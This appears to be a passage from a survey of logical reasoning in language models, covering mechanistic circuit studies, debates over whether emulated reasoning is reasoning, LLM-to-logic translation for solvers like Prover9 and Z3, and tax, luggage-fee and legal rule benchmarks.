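Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, did this for a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, trained to find paths through trees of 16 points. The input lists the links in the tree, then the goal and the root, and the transformer outputs the path from the root to the goal. Each link is like a rule with a single condition. After training on 150,000 trees, the transformer found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, although the training set contained only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

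Suppose point 1 leads to 2 and 3, point 2 leads to 4, and point 4 leads to 5, which is the goal. At point 1, the network has to choose between 2 and 3 before it has written anything else. It does so by working backward from the goal:

- The first layer stores each link's starting point together with its end point, and copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the input.
- The second layer looks for the link that ends at 5 and copies its starting point, 4, to the last position.
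- The third layer does the same for 4 and finds 2.
- The fourth layer does the same for 2 and finds 1, where the path begins.

The next point on the path must therefore be 2. This is backward chaining, which the network does one step per layer, for up to five steps. For longer paths, it also chains backward from other points in the tree at the same time. It stores these pieces at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them in the last layers. If that isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb and tends to select points that lead somewhere over dead ends.

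Brinkmann and colleagues first looked for this information with probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from the network's vectors. After the first layer, a probe could identify both ends of a link perfectly from the vector at the position of the link's end point. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

To test whether the network used this mechanism, the researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention with its output on an unrelated tree in which the same point lay, say, two links above the goal. If the third layer only finds that point, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well after such swaps. For longer paths, swaps in the last two layers did hurt performance, which is consistent with those layers doing other things on such paths. In a separate experiment,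 overwriting the pieces stored at spare positions had almost no effect on paths of up to five steps but a strong effect on longer ones.

This is very strong evidence of a mechanism, and it disproves the claim that a transformer can only match memorized patterns. It doesn't show that large language models work the same way. The network used one token for a point at the start of a link and a different token for the same point at the end of a link, and Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upward. Each point also has only one link leading to it, so the network never has to choose between rules or check several conditions.

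Whether such a circuit develops depends on training. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained a six-layer network on the same task, and a two-layer network to decide whether five implications connect one letter to another. Both networks learned when the training data included the path or the chain of implications. Without those steps, they could learn the tasks only by exploiting biases in how the data was generated. Two layers were enough when the network wrote out the chain, because it then had to find only one link at a time.

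### Circuits in pretrained language models

Nobody trained Gemma or Mistral specifically to solve logic puzzles, so a circuit in one of these models is better evidence about language models in general. It is also harder to find, because each layer has many attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel) and most are irrelevant to the problem.

#### Finding the rule, then the fact

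*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. In a typical problem, "A or B" implies C, and D implies E. A is true, B is false and D is true. The models see a few worked examples and then must write a short proof that C is true. Hong and colleagues looked at the first word of the proof, which should be "A", the fact that makes C true. To write it, a model has to find the right rule and then the right fact.

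They ran the model once on this question and once on the same problem with a question about E. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the second run into the first. If this pushed the model toward "D", the first word of the other proof, the head was involved in the computation. They found four groups of such heads in Gemma-2-9B, which act one after another. The first group finds the rule the question is about, the second passes this information to the end of the input, the third looks up the facts, and the fourth picks the fact to write down.

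To check this, they ran the model on the real question but replaced the outputs of all but 13 heads with those from the run about E. The model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right word. When they left out any one of the four groups of heads, the preference fell to 17% or reversed. Swapping the order of the rules gave further support, because the heads that locate the rule were the most sensitive to the swap.

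Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have similar groups of attention heads, and the larger Gemma also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". But small transformers that Hong and colleagues trained on the same problem did not separate the steps this way, so there is more than one way to solve it. The problem also has a reasoning depth of only 1. The models wrote the correct proof only 70% to 86% of the time, and it is unclear what happens when they fail.

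#### More rules and more models

Chen and colleagues tested four models on 11 rules of propositional logic and some two-step problems, requiring them to answer immediately. The researchers replaced the information from one part of the input with average values, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the models did. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in late ones. This pattern held in all four models. It was also the same when the expression came before the facts, so it did not simply reflect the order of the input.

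The individual heads generalized less well. Chen and colleagues sorted them into heads that mark where a segment ends, heads that pass information along and heads that look up facts. When they disabled the most important heads of all three kinds in Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 97% to as low as 52%, while disabling other heads at random did far less harm. In Mistral-7B, disabling random heads also did serious damage, and in Llama-3.1-8B the three roles were hard to tell apart. The analysis includes only pairs in which the model answered both versions of a problem correctly. For Llama and Mistral that was 35% to 40% of the pairs, so much of their sample could be lucky guesses.

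#### A syllogism solved by suppressing a word

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a circuit in GPT-2 Medium that looks less like logic. The model has to complete a syllogism such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some of its heads raise the score of the wrong answer, B, because B followed "A are" earlier in the text. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and one head in a middle layer then lowers the score of the repeated letter. Later heads carry C to the end of the input, and C gets the highest score.

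Kim and colleagues found this circuit by replacing the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restoring the original activations one component at a time. They confirmed it by showing that the model's preference for the right letter declined when they disabled the circuit's attention heads, and recovered completely when only those heads were active. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "each … is" in place of "all … are".

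They then tried it on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms stand for. It was both necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60%. The model mostly did badly on the other forms, with accuracy as low as 4%. Some larger models, including Llama-3.2-1B, showed a compatible pattern, but Qwen2.5 suppressed the repeated term at a different position.

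Suppressing a repeated term gives the right answer here, but it isn't a valid rule of inference. On its own, it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so we don't know whether GPT-2 would make this mistake. They conclude that the model has learned something transferable, but not abstract logical rules.

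Real words also interfered with the circuit, which was no longer sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond". In another test, Kim and colleagues changed the subject of the syllogism, which is irrelevant to the choice between the two candidate answers. With letters, this made no difference on average, but with words it shifted the model's preference considerably. This suggests that, at least in small models, the content effect comes from other heads that encode knowledge about the world and also influence the result.

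Maltoni and Ferrara point out that studies of pretrained models often can't rule out that a circuit is a sophisticated shortcut. We can know which heads a model uses to find a rule without knowing whether it would apply the rule correctly in an unfamiliar problem. To find out, we would have to work out from the circuit when it should fail and then test those cases. None of these three studies does this for long proofs.

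### Whether reliable emulation is reasoning

Clark and colleagues left open whether RuleTaker was actually reasoning or only reproducing the results of reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that reproducing those results can be a form of reasoning. It defines reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and holds that this ability can be purely behavioral. On this view, a reasoning model's imitation of a person thinking out loud does what reasoning is supposed to do, because it lets the model use its own earlier output, detect mistakes and reach conclusions it could not otherwise have reached.

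Kempt and Lavie support this with a comparison to people. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and adults use methods whose principles they don't understand. Someone can do long division correctly without knowing why it works, and we would normally still say that they worked out the answer. Kempt and Lavie conclude that "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase for language models, no longer fits. They don't claim that models understand anything. They describe machine reasoning as brittle and short on common sense, and warn that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

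Kempt and Lavie also set out the case against their view. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Felin and Holweg distinguish computation, which turns inputs into outputs, from reasoning, which starts from beliefs about what causes what. People can reject a claim because it is impossible, even if it resembles many true ones. A language model has only learned from data which statements tend to occur together, so on this view it has no basis for strict deduction. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that creating human-level cognition computationally would require impossible resources, even under idealized conditions. Kempt and Lavie reply that these arguments underestimate what the models can already do, and that most people can't reason like Aristotle or Newton either.

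If strict deduction means writing proofs in which every step is valid, then Gemini 2.5 Pro's machine-checked proofs show that language models can do it. The symbols in those proofs don't stand for anything, so beliefs about causes don't matter there. Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger when a conclusion depends on how the world works and the text doesn't explain it. In those cases, the argument predicts errors that people with ordinary experience would not make, and researchers can test for them.

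Whether a model's written steps report what the network computes is also an empirical question. Kempt and Lavie consider the possibility that the steps put an underlying manipulation of symbols into words, and find little reason so far to believe it. Johnson-Laird and Ragni proposed in 2023 that tests of machine intelligence should include examining the program itself, which circuit studies have begun to do. Their results so far are mixed. Brinkmann and colleagues found a network that does chain backward, but GPT-2 completes syllogisms by a method that logicians would not endorse.

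Reliability can also be measured, but even perfect reliability would not settle whether reasoning requires understanding. Yu and colleagues define reasoning as drawing a new conclusion from several pieces of knowledge. Their definition does not mention understanding, and a Prolog interpreter might meet it. Someone who thinks reasoning requires a grasp of what the words mean will deny that Prolog reasons, however many proofs it gets right, and can consistently deny that a language model reasons.

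## Translating language into logic for a solver, compared with reasoning in language

A language model reads English well, but some of its reasoning steps are invalid. Many researchers therefore pair it with a solver, such as a Prolog interpreter, which never takes an invalid step. Because the solver can't read English, the language model first translates the premises and the question into logic, a task known as autoformalization. The solver then derives the answer.

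### From the passage to an answer

With the passage about Rosa, such a system works like this:

1. The language model chooses a vocabulary, such as teaches(*x*), member(*x*), may-borrow-maps(*x*) and the name Rosa.
2. It translates every premise and the question into formulas that use this vocabulary.
3. A program checks the formulas for mistakes such as a missing bracket or an undeclared predicate. If it finds one, it sends an error message back to the model, which tries again.
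4. Like QA3, the solver tries to prove that Rosa may borrow maps and, if that fails, that she may not. If it can prove neither, the answer is "unknown".

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern of having a language model translate a problem into logic for a solver. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, passes each problem to one of several solvers and can use the solver's error messages to correct the translation. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, has the model translate each problem several times and takes a majority vote among the prover's answers. SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, turns each problem into a satisfiability problem. All three translate the whole problem at once, so a single incorrect formula can make the answer wrong.

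Suppose the model takes "anyone" in "Anyone who teaches at the school is a member" to mean "someone":

∃*x* (teaches(*x*) ∧ member(*x*))

Now the rule guarantees only that at least one teacher is a member. That teacher might not be Rosa, so the solver answers "unknown". The opposite mistake can produce a wrong answer. If the library also announced that some members may borrow atlases, and the model wrote "for all" instead of "there exists", the solver would prove that Rosa may borrow them.

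Inconsistent names also cause problems. If one rule uses member(*x*) and the other uses library-member(*x*), the two rules no longer connect, and the answer is again "unknown". The program in step 3 will detect this only if the model forgot to declare one of the names. It won't detect the wrong quantifiers, because those formulas are well-formed.

### Five models with and without a prover

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) compared these methods on the same five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used 225 problems from ProofWriter, where templates produced the English, and 182 from FOLIO, which experts wrote. They also used 210 problems from ProverQA that take six to nine steps, where a language model put formal problems into words. The table shows average accuracy over the five models.

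| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 83.2 | 65.4 |
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| Translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| Hybrid | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 |

The third row shows a plain version of the system described above, with the theorem prover Prover9 as the solver. Logic-LM used chain of thought whenever its translation didn't run, so its scores mix the two methods.

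Translating into logic for a solver scored ten points higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter and three points lower on FOLIO. On ProofWriter, the model only has to reverse the templates that generated the sentences. "Smart people are furry" has one obvious formula, other sentences use the same word for the same property, and the text states everything the proof needs.

FOLIO's human-written sentences are more natural, but they leave things out. In one problem, all restaurants with a rating above 9 are on Yelp's list of recommendations, and the other premises imply that Subway has such a rating. No premise states that Subway is a restaurant. A human reader assumes this without noticing, but the prover can't. ProverQA has similar gaps. One of its problems is about a snake called Forest and includes the rule that stealthy or agile snakes are adaptable. The translation used Snake(*x*) in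 that rule and CarnivorousSnake(*x*) in another, and nothing in the premises made Forest a Snake, so the prover could not apply the rule.

On FOLIO, gaps like these led to missing answers more often than wrong ones. Translation identified only 71% of the true conclusions and 62% of the false ones, but its "true" answers were right 91% of the time and its "false" answers 99% of the time.

#### Models that stop too early

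Language models reasoning in English also left many questions open, in their case because they stopped their proofs too early. Canoğlu and Qara asked each model to write its proof as a list of steps and then give a verdict. On ProverQA, the models answered "uncertain" to 47% of the questions that had a definite answer, and gave the opposite of the right answer to only 1.4%. Their steps were mostly valid, but the proofs behind an "uncertain" verdict had 4.9 steps on average, compared with 8.7 for correct "true" and "false" verdicts. In a ProofWriter problem, Grok 4.3 correctly derived that Bob is smart because he is cold, then stated that nothing connects Bob to being green. The prover applied four more rules to show that he is furry, big, kind and therefore not green.

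In the hybrid method, the model writes its proof in English and notes which premises or earlier steps support each step. The system then translates each step separately, and Prover9 checks whether it follows. The system keeps the model's verdict if it is "true" or "false". If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed.

This raised accuracy on ProverQA from 65.0% to 78.8%, but accuracy was already 77.0% when the prover got the original premises without any of the model's steps. Most of the gain therefore comes from trying a second method when the model gives up. The checked steps added only 1.8 points on ProverQA and 1.5 on FOLIO (from 86.9% to 88.4%). The hybrid also provides limited guarantees, because a "true" or "false" verdict stands even if the steps behind it fail the check.

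#### How far the comparison reaches

The test sets are small. On FOLIO, the gap between chain of thought and translation is about six problems, which could easily be luck. The hybrid's lead over every other method on FOLIO and ProverQA is statistically significant when averaged over the five models. The evidence is weaker for individual models, where its lead over Logic-LM is significant only for GPT-5 Nano on FOLIO.

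These models are also cheaper than the leading ones. All five ran with reasoning switched on or at its default setting, so the first two rows of the table don't show how models perform without reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt called for only a short explanation, but most of the models had probably reasoned at length before writing it. The gains from translation also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On ProofWriter, translation raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 72.9% to 94.7%, but GPT-5 Nano only from 96.0% to 99.1%.

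Stronger reasoning models leave less room for a solver to improve results. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect without a solver on PrOntoQA problems of one to three steps. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines facts such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. On the ZebraLogic benchmark, a 24-billion-parameter model with a solver solved 97.9% of the puzzles, while o3-mini alone solved 91.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 100% on ZebraLogic, so small models with a solver no longer lead on that benchmark.

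Solvers still have a clear advantage on large problems, such as the deep Prolog programs that GPT-5.5 failed on. Those programs need no translation, but Skaisgiris and colleagues found a similar advantage on puzzles written in English. They created 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten properties. Working alone, the open model gpt-oss-20b reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle and solved none. With the solver, it solved 85%.

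### How well models translate

Estimates of translation quality vary widely, partly because researchers measure it differently. The paper that introduced the FOLIO dataset reported about 52% accuracy for GPT-4 without worked examples, while the paper on another dataset, MALLS, reported around 80%. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, criticize both figures. FOLIO's measure checks only whether the prover reaches the right verdict on a whole story, so one mistranslated sentence can lower the score as much as ten. MALLS compares formulas using truth tables that ignore quantifiers, so a formula with "some" in place of "every" can receive a perfect score. The MALLS guidelines also told annotators that "A turtle has a shell and can swim" could mean that at least one turtle does.

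Brunello and colleagues supplied the vocabulary so that they could test formula writing separately from vocabulary choice. They used the solver Z3 to check whether each formula was equivalent to a reference formula. The best model they tested, o3-mini, correctly translated 94% of 159 sentences from a logic textbook's exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. The textbook collection has never been public, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. In another task, o3-mini had to pick the right formula from a list in which each wrong formula differed from the right one by one small change, such as an added "not". It chose correctly for 100% of the textbook sentences and 95% of the FOLIO sentences.

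GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini both missed 302 of the FOLIO sentences on every attempt, but in 93 of these cases FOLIO's reference formula was wrong.

A FOLIO problem has about five premises and a conclusion. If errors were independent, a model that translated 80% of sentences correctly would get all six right only 26% of the time, and even at 94% per sentence it would manage only 69%. Yet whole-problem translation answered 77.5% of the FOLIO questions correctly in Canoğlu and Qara's test. Their models were newer, and many proofs don't need every premise. An answer can also be right when a formula is wrong. If a model translated "Rosa teaches at the school" as member(Rosa), the solver would still conclude that she may borrow maps. Judging translations by the answers can miss such errors, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based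 Autoformalization*, but most of the studies they cover do so.

The survey also explains why translation is easier when the vocabulary is supplied. "Every student passed some exam" has several correct translations. One uses a predicate that relates a student to an exam, another uses a single predicate for having passed some exam, and a third adds grades. With the second, a model can't later represent which exam somebody passed. Similarly, teaches(Rosa) is fine for the library's passage, but if the town has two schools and only one gives its teachers membership, the formula has to name the school. The right vocabulary depends on the rest of the text and on what people will ask. None of the work in the survey evaluates this choice directly.

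### Checking that a formula means what the sentence means

With the right support, models now rarely produce formulas that don't run. In *NL2Logic*, by Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), a model analyzes a sentence clause by clause and an ordinary program writes the code. About 99% of the results were syntactically correct. But a syntactically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The sentence describes Rina as either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. In the printed formula, the student is aware and the non-student is not.

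To catch such errors, a program has to compare the formula with the sentence. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) does this without a language model, using a large hand-written grammar of English to derive the sentence's possible readings. "Every student read a book", for instance, has one reading in which all the students read the same book and another in which the books may differ. Z3 then checks whether the formula is equivalent to any of these readings. The formula passes if it matches one and fails if a complete search finds no match. Otherwise the system gives no verdict.

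Clark and Katz then let a solver answer a question only if the question and every premise had passed. All its answers on ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA were correct, but it left many questions unanswered, and on ProofWriter it answered only 25.5%. When the solver used the first translation that ran, it answered 76.5% of all the questions correctly, and about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong.

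These three datasets use simple, regular English, and the system needed separate settings for each one's conventions. It would probably leave more questions unanswered on prose like FOLIO's. The grammar also allows readings that people rarely intend. For example, it accepted formulas meaning "no A is B" for sentences of the form "some A is not B".

Language models can also judge translations, but the small ones in this study did so badly. On a set of deliberately difficult long sentences, the best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones. Repair was also hard. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave the model up to three more attempts at each. Asking it to try again fixed 4.8%, and describing the problem fixed 22.8%. Showing it the grammar's readings, which included the correct formula, fixed 62.6%.

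#### Premises the text doesn't support

A model can also write a premise that isn't in the text. If it has already reached the answer that Rosa may borrow maps, it might list may-borrow-maps(Rosa) as a fact, and the solver would "prove" it without applying any rules. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by accepting as facts only statements that no rule could derive. In the library example, the model could write teaches(Rosa) but not member(Rosa) or may-borrow-maps(Rosa). The restriction is crude, since it would exclude member(Rosa) even if the passage stated that Rosa is a member.

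For the facts that remain, their system can use a language model to check each one against the source. On a set of questions about contracts, the system answered only when two separate translations led to the same result. Adding the fact check removed a quarter of DeepSeek's remaining wrong answers but left more questions unanswered. The checker may misread the source in the same way as the translator, so the result is less certain than a proof.

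#### Clues from the solver

Sometimes the solver's results show that a translation must be wrong. Every PrOntoQA question is either true or false, so McGinness and Baumgartner ran Z3 on the question and on its negation. If both gave the same result, the model had to correct its translation. Zebra puzzles have exactly one solution, so Skaisgiris and colleagues told the model that its clues were too strict if the solver found no solution, and too loose if it found several. This feedback raised gpt-oss-20b's score on the ordinary puzzles from 69.4% to 84.7%. The best model scored 97.9% with or without it.

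Both checks work only if we already know something about the answer. A library notice may not settle whether Tom is allowed to borrow maps, so a result of "unknown" could come from a bad translation or a correct one.

### What a solver costs and saves

Solvers use very little computation. In McGinness and Baumgartner's experiments, Z3 took 1 to 10 milliseconds of processor time per problem, plus about a third of a second to start up and read the input. The language model uses most of the computation, but it can be much smaller if it only has to translate. Models with under 15 billion parameters, combined with Z3, were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA and used about 20% of the computation that DeepSeek-R1 needed to reason through the problems. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can make the same calculation for o3 or Gemini.

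Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, ran a four-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer to solve ordering problems. Translating each problem into logic once and then running a solver gave 98.3% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for a vote among five sampled answers. They used a very small formal language, with predicates such as before(*x*, *y*), because small models have trouble with full first-order logic. On another kind of ordering problem, the model already did well when it answered directly, so the solver was not worth the extra work. A second model, Phi-4-mini, often failed to produce usable formulas for those problems.

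Checking meaning takes more computation than translating. Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid translates each step of the model's proof separately and runs the prover on it, with another round if the verdict is "uncertain". A long proof can therefore take many more calls to the language model than a single chain of thought.

### Whether the error has only moved

Clark and Katz argue that combining a language model with a solver moves the risk of wrong reasoning to the translation. The solver's soundness guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the formulas, and a formal proof can make a wrong answer look more trustworthy than it is.

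One reply is that mistakes in formulas are easier to find than mistakes in a chain of thought. Canoğlu and Qara's results partly support this. When the model was uncertain and the prover's answer was used instead, 378 answers changed, and 52 of the new answers were wrong. In 41 of those 52 cases, the formulas contradicted each other.

One of these problems is about Michelle. A premise states that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. Michelle can't express herself, but other premises imply that she thinks outside the box. The intended meaning was "one or the other but not both", and under that reading Michelle does both. The model translated it as an inclusive "or", which makes the premises contradictory. Any statement follows from contradictory premises, so the prover could prove the first one it tried, that Michelle is creative, although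 the right answer was "false".

A solver can test for contradictions automatically. On ProverQA, refusing to answer from contradictory formulas would raise the share of correct changes from 78% to 96%. Overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, but only because some of the meaningless proofs from contradictory formulas happened to give the right answer. The test is still better for someone who has to rely on the answers.

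But all six of the wrong changes on FOLIO came from consistent formulas, so the test would have caught none of them, and FOLIO is the dataset whose English is most like what people write. To find errors like these, somebody has to compare the formulas with the text.

That comparison is feasible because a simple program can turn formulas back into stiff but exact English. A librarian could read "There is someone who teaches at the school and is a member" and see that it isn't the rule. A mistranslated rule is also wrong in one place, whereas an error in a chain of thought may occur at any step and differ from one question to the next. Once the librarian has approved the formulas for the borrowing rules, the solver can apply them to thousands of readers. Each question still needs to be translated, but questions such as "May Rosa borrow maps?" can follow a fixed pattern.

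The reply is much weaker if a model translates a new text for every question and nobody checks the translations, because the user then has to trust them instead of the chain of thought. Translation can still be worthwhile when the text is simple and the proof is long, because the solver is as reliable on the last step as on the first. It helps less with short problems in complicated prose, which are easy to mistranslate and leave the solver few steps to carry out.

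### When the model chooses to write formal code

In all these systems, the researchers decided that the model should use a solver and told it how. A chatbot that can run programs may also decide to use one itself. Given a long puzzle, it might write a Prolog program or a list of constraints in Python, run it and report the answer. Claude Opus 5 scored much higher on the harder problems in *HyperLogic* when it could run code.

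This approach can replace formal representations for storing knowledge, but it still uses them to derive answers. The interpreter works from a Prolog program, and McCarthy could have taken this as support for his prediction that anyone who tried to do without logic would end up bringing most of it back. But nobody had to interview an expert and write the rules by hand, the work that held back older systems. The library can keep its rules in English and have the model produce a formal version when one is needed to answer a question.

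Translating the text into logic anew for each question also makes edits less reliable. Users of Green's QA3 could delete one axiom and know that every later answer would reflect the change. A librarian who edits the notice has to trust the model to translate the new sentence correctly every time, and the model may translate it differently from one question to the next. If the library keeps one approved program instead, it has a formal knowledge base again, and someone has to update it whenever the notice changes.

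## Rules as they are written in law, policy and everyday speech

Before a librarian can approve a formal version of the borrowing rules, someone has to decide what the rules mean. "Members may borrow maps" clearly covers a folded road map, but it may or may not cover a globe. In most of the tests so far, programs generated the rules, so such questions seldom came up. Rules that people write for one another contain vague terms and exceptions, and depend on much unstated background.

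### Strict about the premises, relaxed about the gaps

Clark and colleagues want reasoning to be rigorous but also to tolerate loose phrasing and obvious gaps, and they concede that, strictly speaking, these aims conflict.

The RuleTaker data treat "Charlie has green teeth" as meaning that Charlie is green. That is a reasonable guess about what a crowdworker meant, but it would not be reasonable if the sentence appeared in a dentist's notes. RuleTaker made the opposite mistake when it concluded that a car was not working because nothing said it had gas. Most people would assume the car had gas unless told otherwise.

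To conclude from "Buildings have roofs" that a house has a roof, a system needs the unstated premise that houses are buildings. Clark and colleagues want the system to drop that premise if the text contradicts it.

### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

Tax law depends on defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can withdraw a conclusion. Section 7703 of the US tax code determines who counts as married, and one subsection makes an exception for people who are legally separated under a court decree. A simplified version would be:

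wed(*x*) ∧ not separated-by-decree(*x*) → counts-as-married(*x*)

Here "not" means "nothing shows that", as it does in Prolog. If the file records only that Alice and Bob married in 1993, Alice counts as married. If someone adds a decree of separation, she no longer counts as married, even though the wedding still took place and the rule hasn't changed.

As with the default rule about library members, the logic has to allow conclusions from the absence of a proof, so whoever writes the rules must decide how to treat missing information for each predicate. If a tax file doesn't mention a decree, there probably isn't one, but if it doesn't mention Alice's income, that is a poor reason to conclude that she earned nothing.

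Yu and colleagues explain that a deduction is complete once it has enough premises to support it, whereas a defeasible conclusion can become stronger or weaker with each new fact. A language model therefore has to look for reasons against a defeasible conclusion as well as for it, and the difficulty is knowing when to stop. Yu and colleagues add that people with different background knowledge can reach opposite conclusions, which makes it more important for a model to state its premises.

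### Nine sections of tax law

Lawyers and programmers were writing statutes as programs long before language models. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues translated most of the British Nationality Act into about 150 Prolog rules. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) turned this kind of work into a test called SARA. They simplified nine sections of the US tax code and wrote 376 short cases. The task in 276 cases is to decide whether a provision applies to someone, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax a person owes.

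The researchers also translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program answered every case correctly. It needed some knowledge that the statutes leave out, for example that a marriage ends when one spouse dies, and that anything begun but not ended is still going on. Fifty of the provisions contain an exception or require substituting one term for another. Models based on BERT scored between 48% and 55% on the yes-or-no cases, where guessing would score 50%. They did about as well without the statutes, so they were evidently not using them.

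Five years later, language models could answer many of the harder questions. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested them on the 100 questions about amounts in three ways. In the first, the model read the statutes and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated the relevant statutes and the facts into Prolog, and an interpreter calculated the tax. In the third, the researchers supplied the handwritten Prolog statutes and five similar cases as examples, so the model only had to translate the facts. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar, and a program that failed to run counted as no answer.

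| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prose | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Own Prolog | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Handwritten statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | Prose | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Own Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Handwritten statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Prose | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Own Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Handwritten statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 |

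Writing its own Prolog helped o3 a great deal, but GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it wrote Prolog than when it answered in prose. It also gave fewer wrong answers with Prolog, mainly because a third of its programs produced no answer. When the researchers ran GPT-5 twice in prose and accepted only matching answers, it got 73 cases right and 9 wrong, which is more right and fewer wrong than with Prolog.

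All three models did best with the handwritten statutes, and GPT-4.1, the weakest of them in prose, did as well as GPT-5. The five examples may explain part of this gain.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost a company that paid for its own mistakes. They counted any tax a client overpaid, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each case passed to a human. GPT-5 would cost about $299 per case when reasoning in prose, $123 when writing its own Prolog, and $16 when using statutes translated by hand. The $299 figure is very uncertain because a few large errors dominate it, and the $16 figure excludes the cost of translating the statutes.

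### Luggage fees, basketball contracts and housing law

SARA's statutes are simplified. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 95 rules that were in force, covering American Airlines luggage fees, NBA player contracts and trades, and federal income tax. It contains 816 problems at three levels of difficulty.

The models of late 2024 did badly. On the easiest luggage problems, GPT-4o used 62% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 86% of the rules it used, but it got only 2% of the totals right, because missing one rule is enough to make a total wrong. The reasoning model o1-preview got 54% of the easiest luggage problems right and 21% of the hardest.

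Models mainly overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions. For example, a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of the two fees, but one model added the $200 and $30 fees for a 98-pound bag instead of charging only $200. Having the models write and run Python code raised scores considerably, but they were still far from perfect.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) combines SARA and these luggage problems with questions about state housing law and 242 appeals in immigration cases, for a total of 6,232 tasks. "Deontic" refers to what is required, permitted or forbidden. The paper tests models on a small, hard selection from each area. The models answered in prose, wrote a Prolog program without examples, or wrote one after seeing example programs. The table gives accuracy for tax owed and luggage. The other columns give macro F1, a measure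 out of 100 that weights both possible answers equally.

| Model | Method | Tax owed | Luggage | Tax, yes or no | Housing | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Prose | 33.5 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 20.8 | 52.6 |
| o3 | Prolog | 44.4 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 | 48.5 |
| o3 | Prolog with examples | 15.2 | 90.8 | 29.5 | 43.0 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose | 20.7 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prolog | 27.6 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 33.4 | 51.5 |
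| GPT-5.2 | Prolog with examples | 17.1 | 77.9 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prose | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prolog | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prolog with examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 63.1 |

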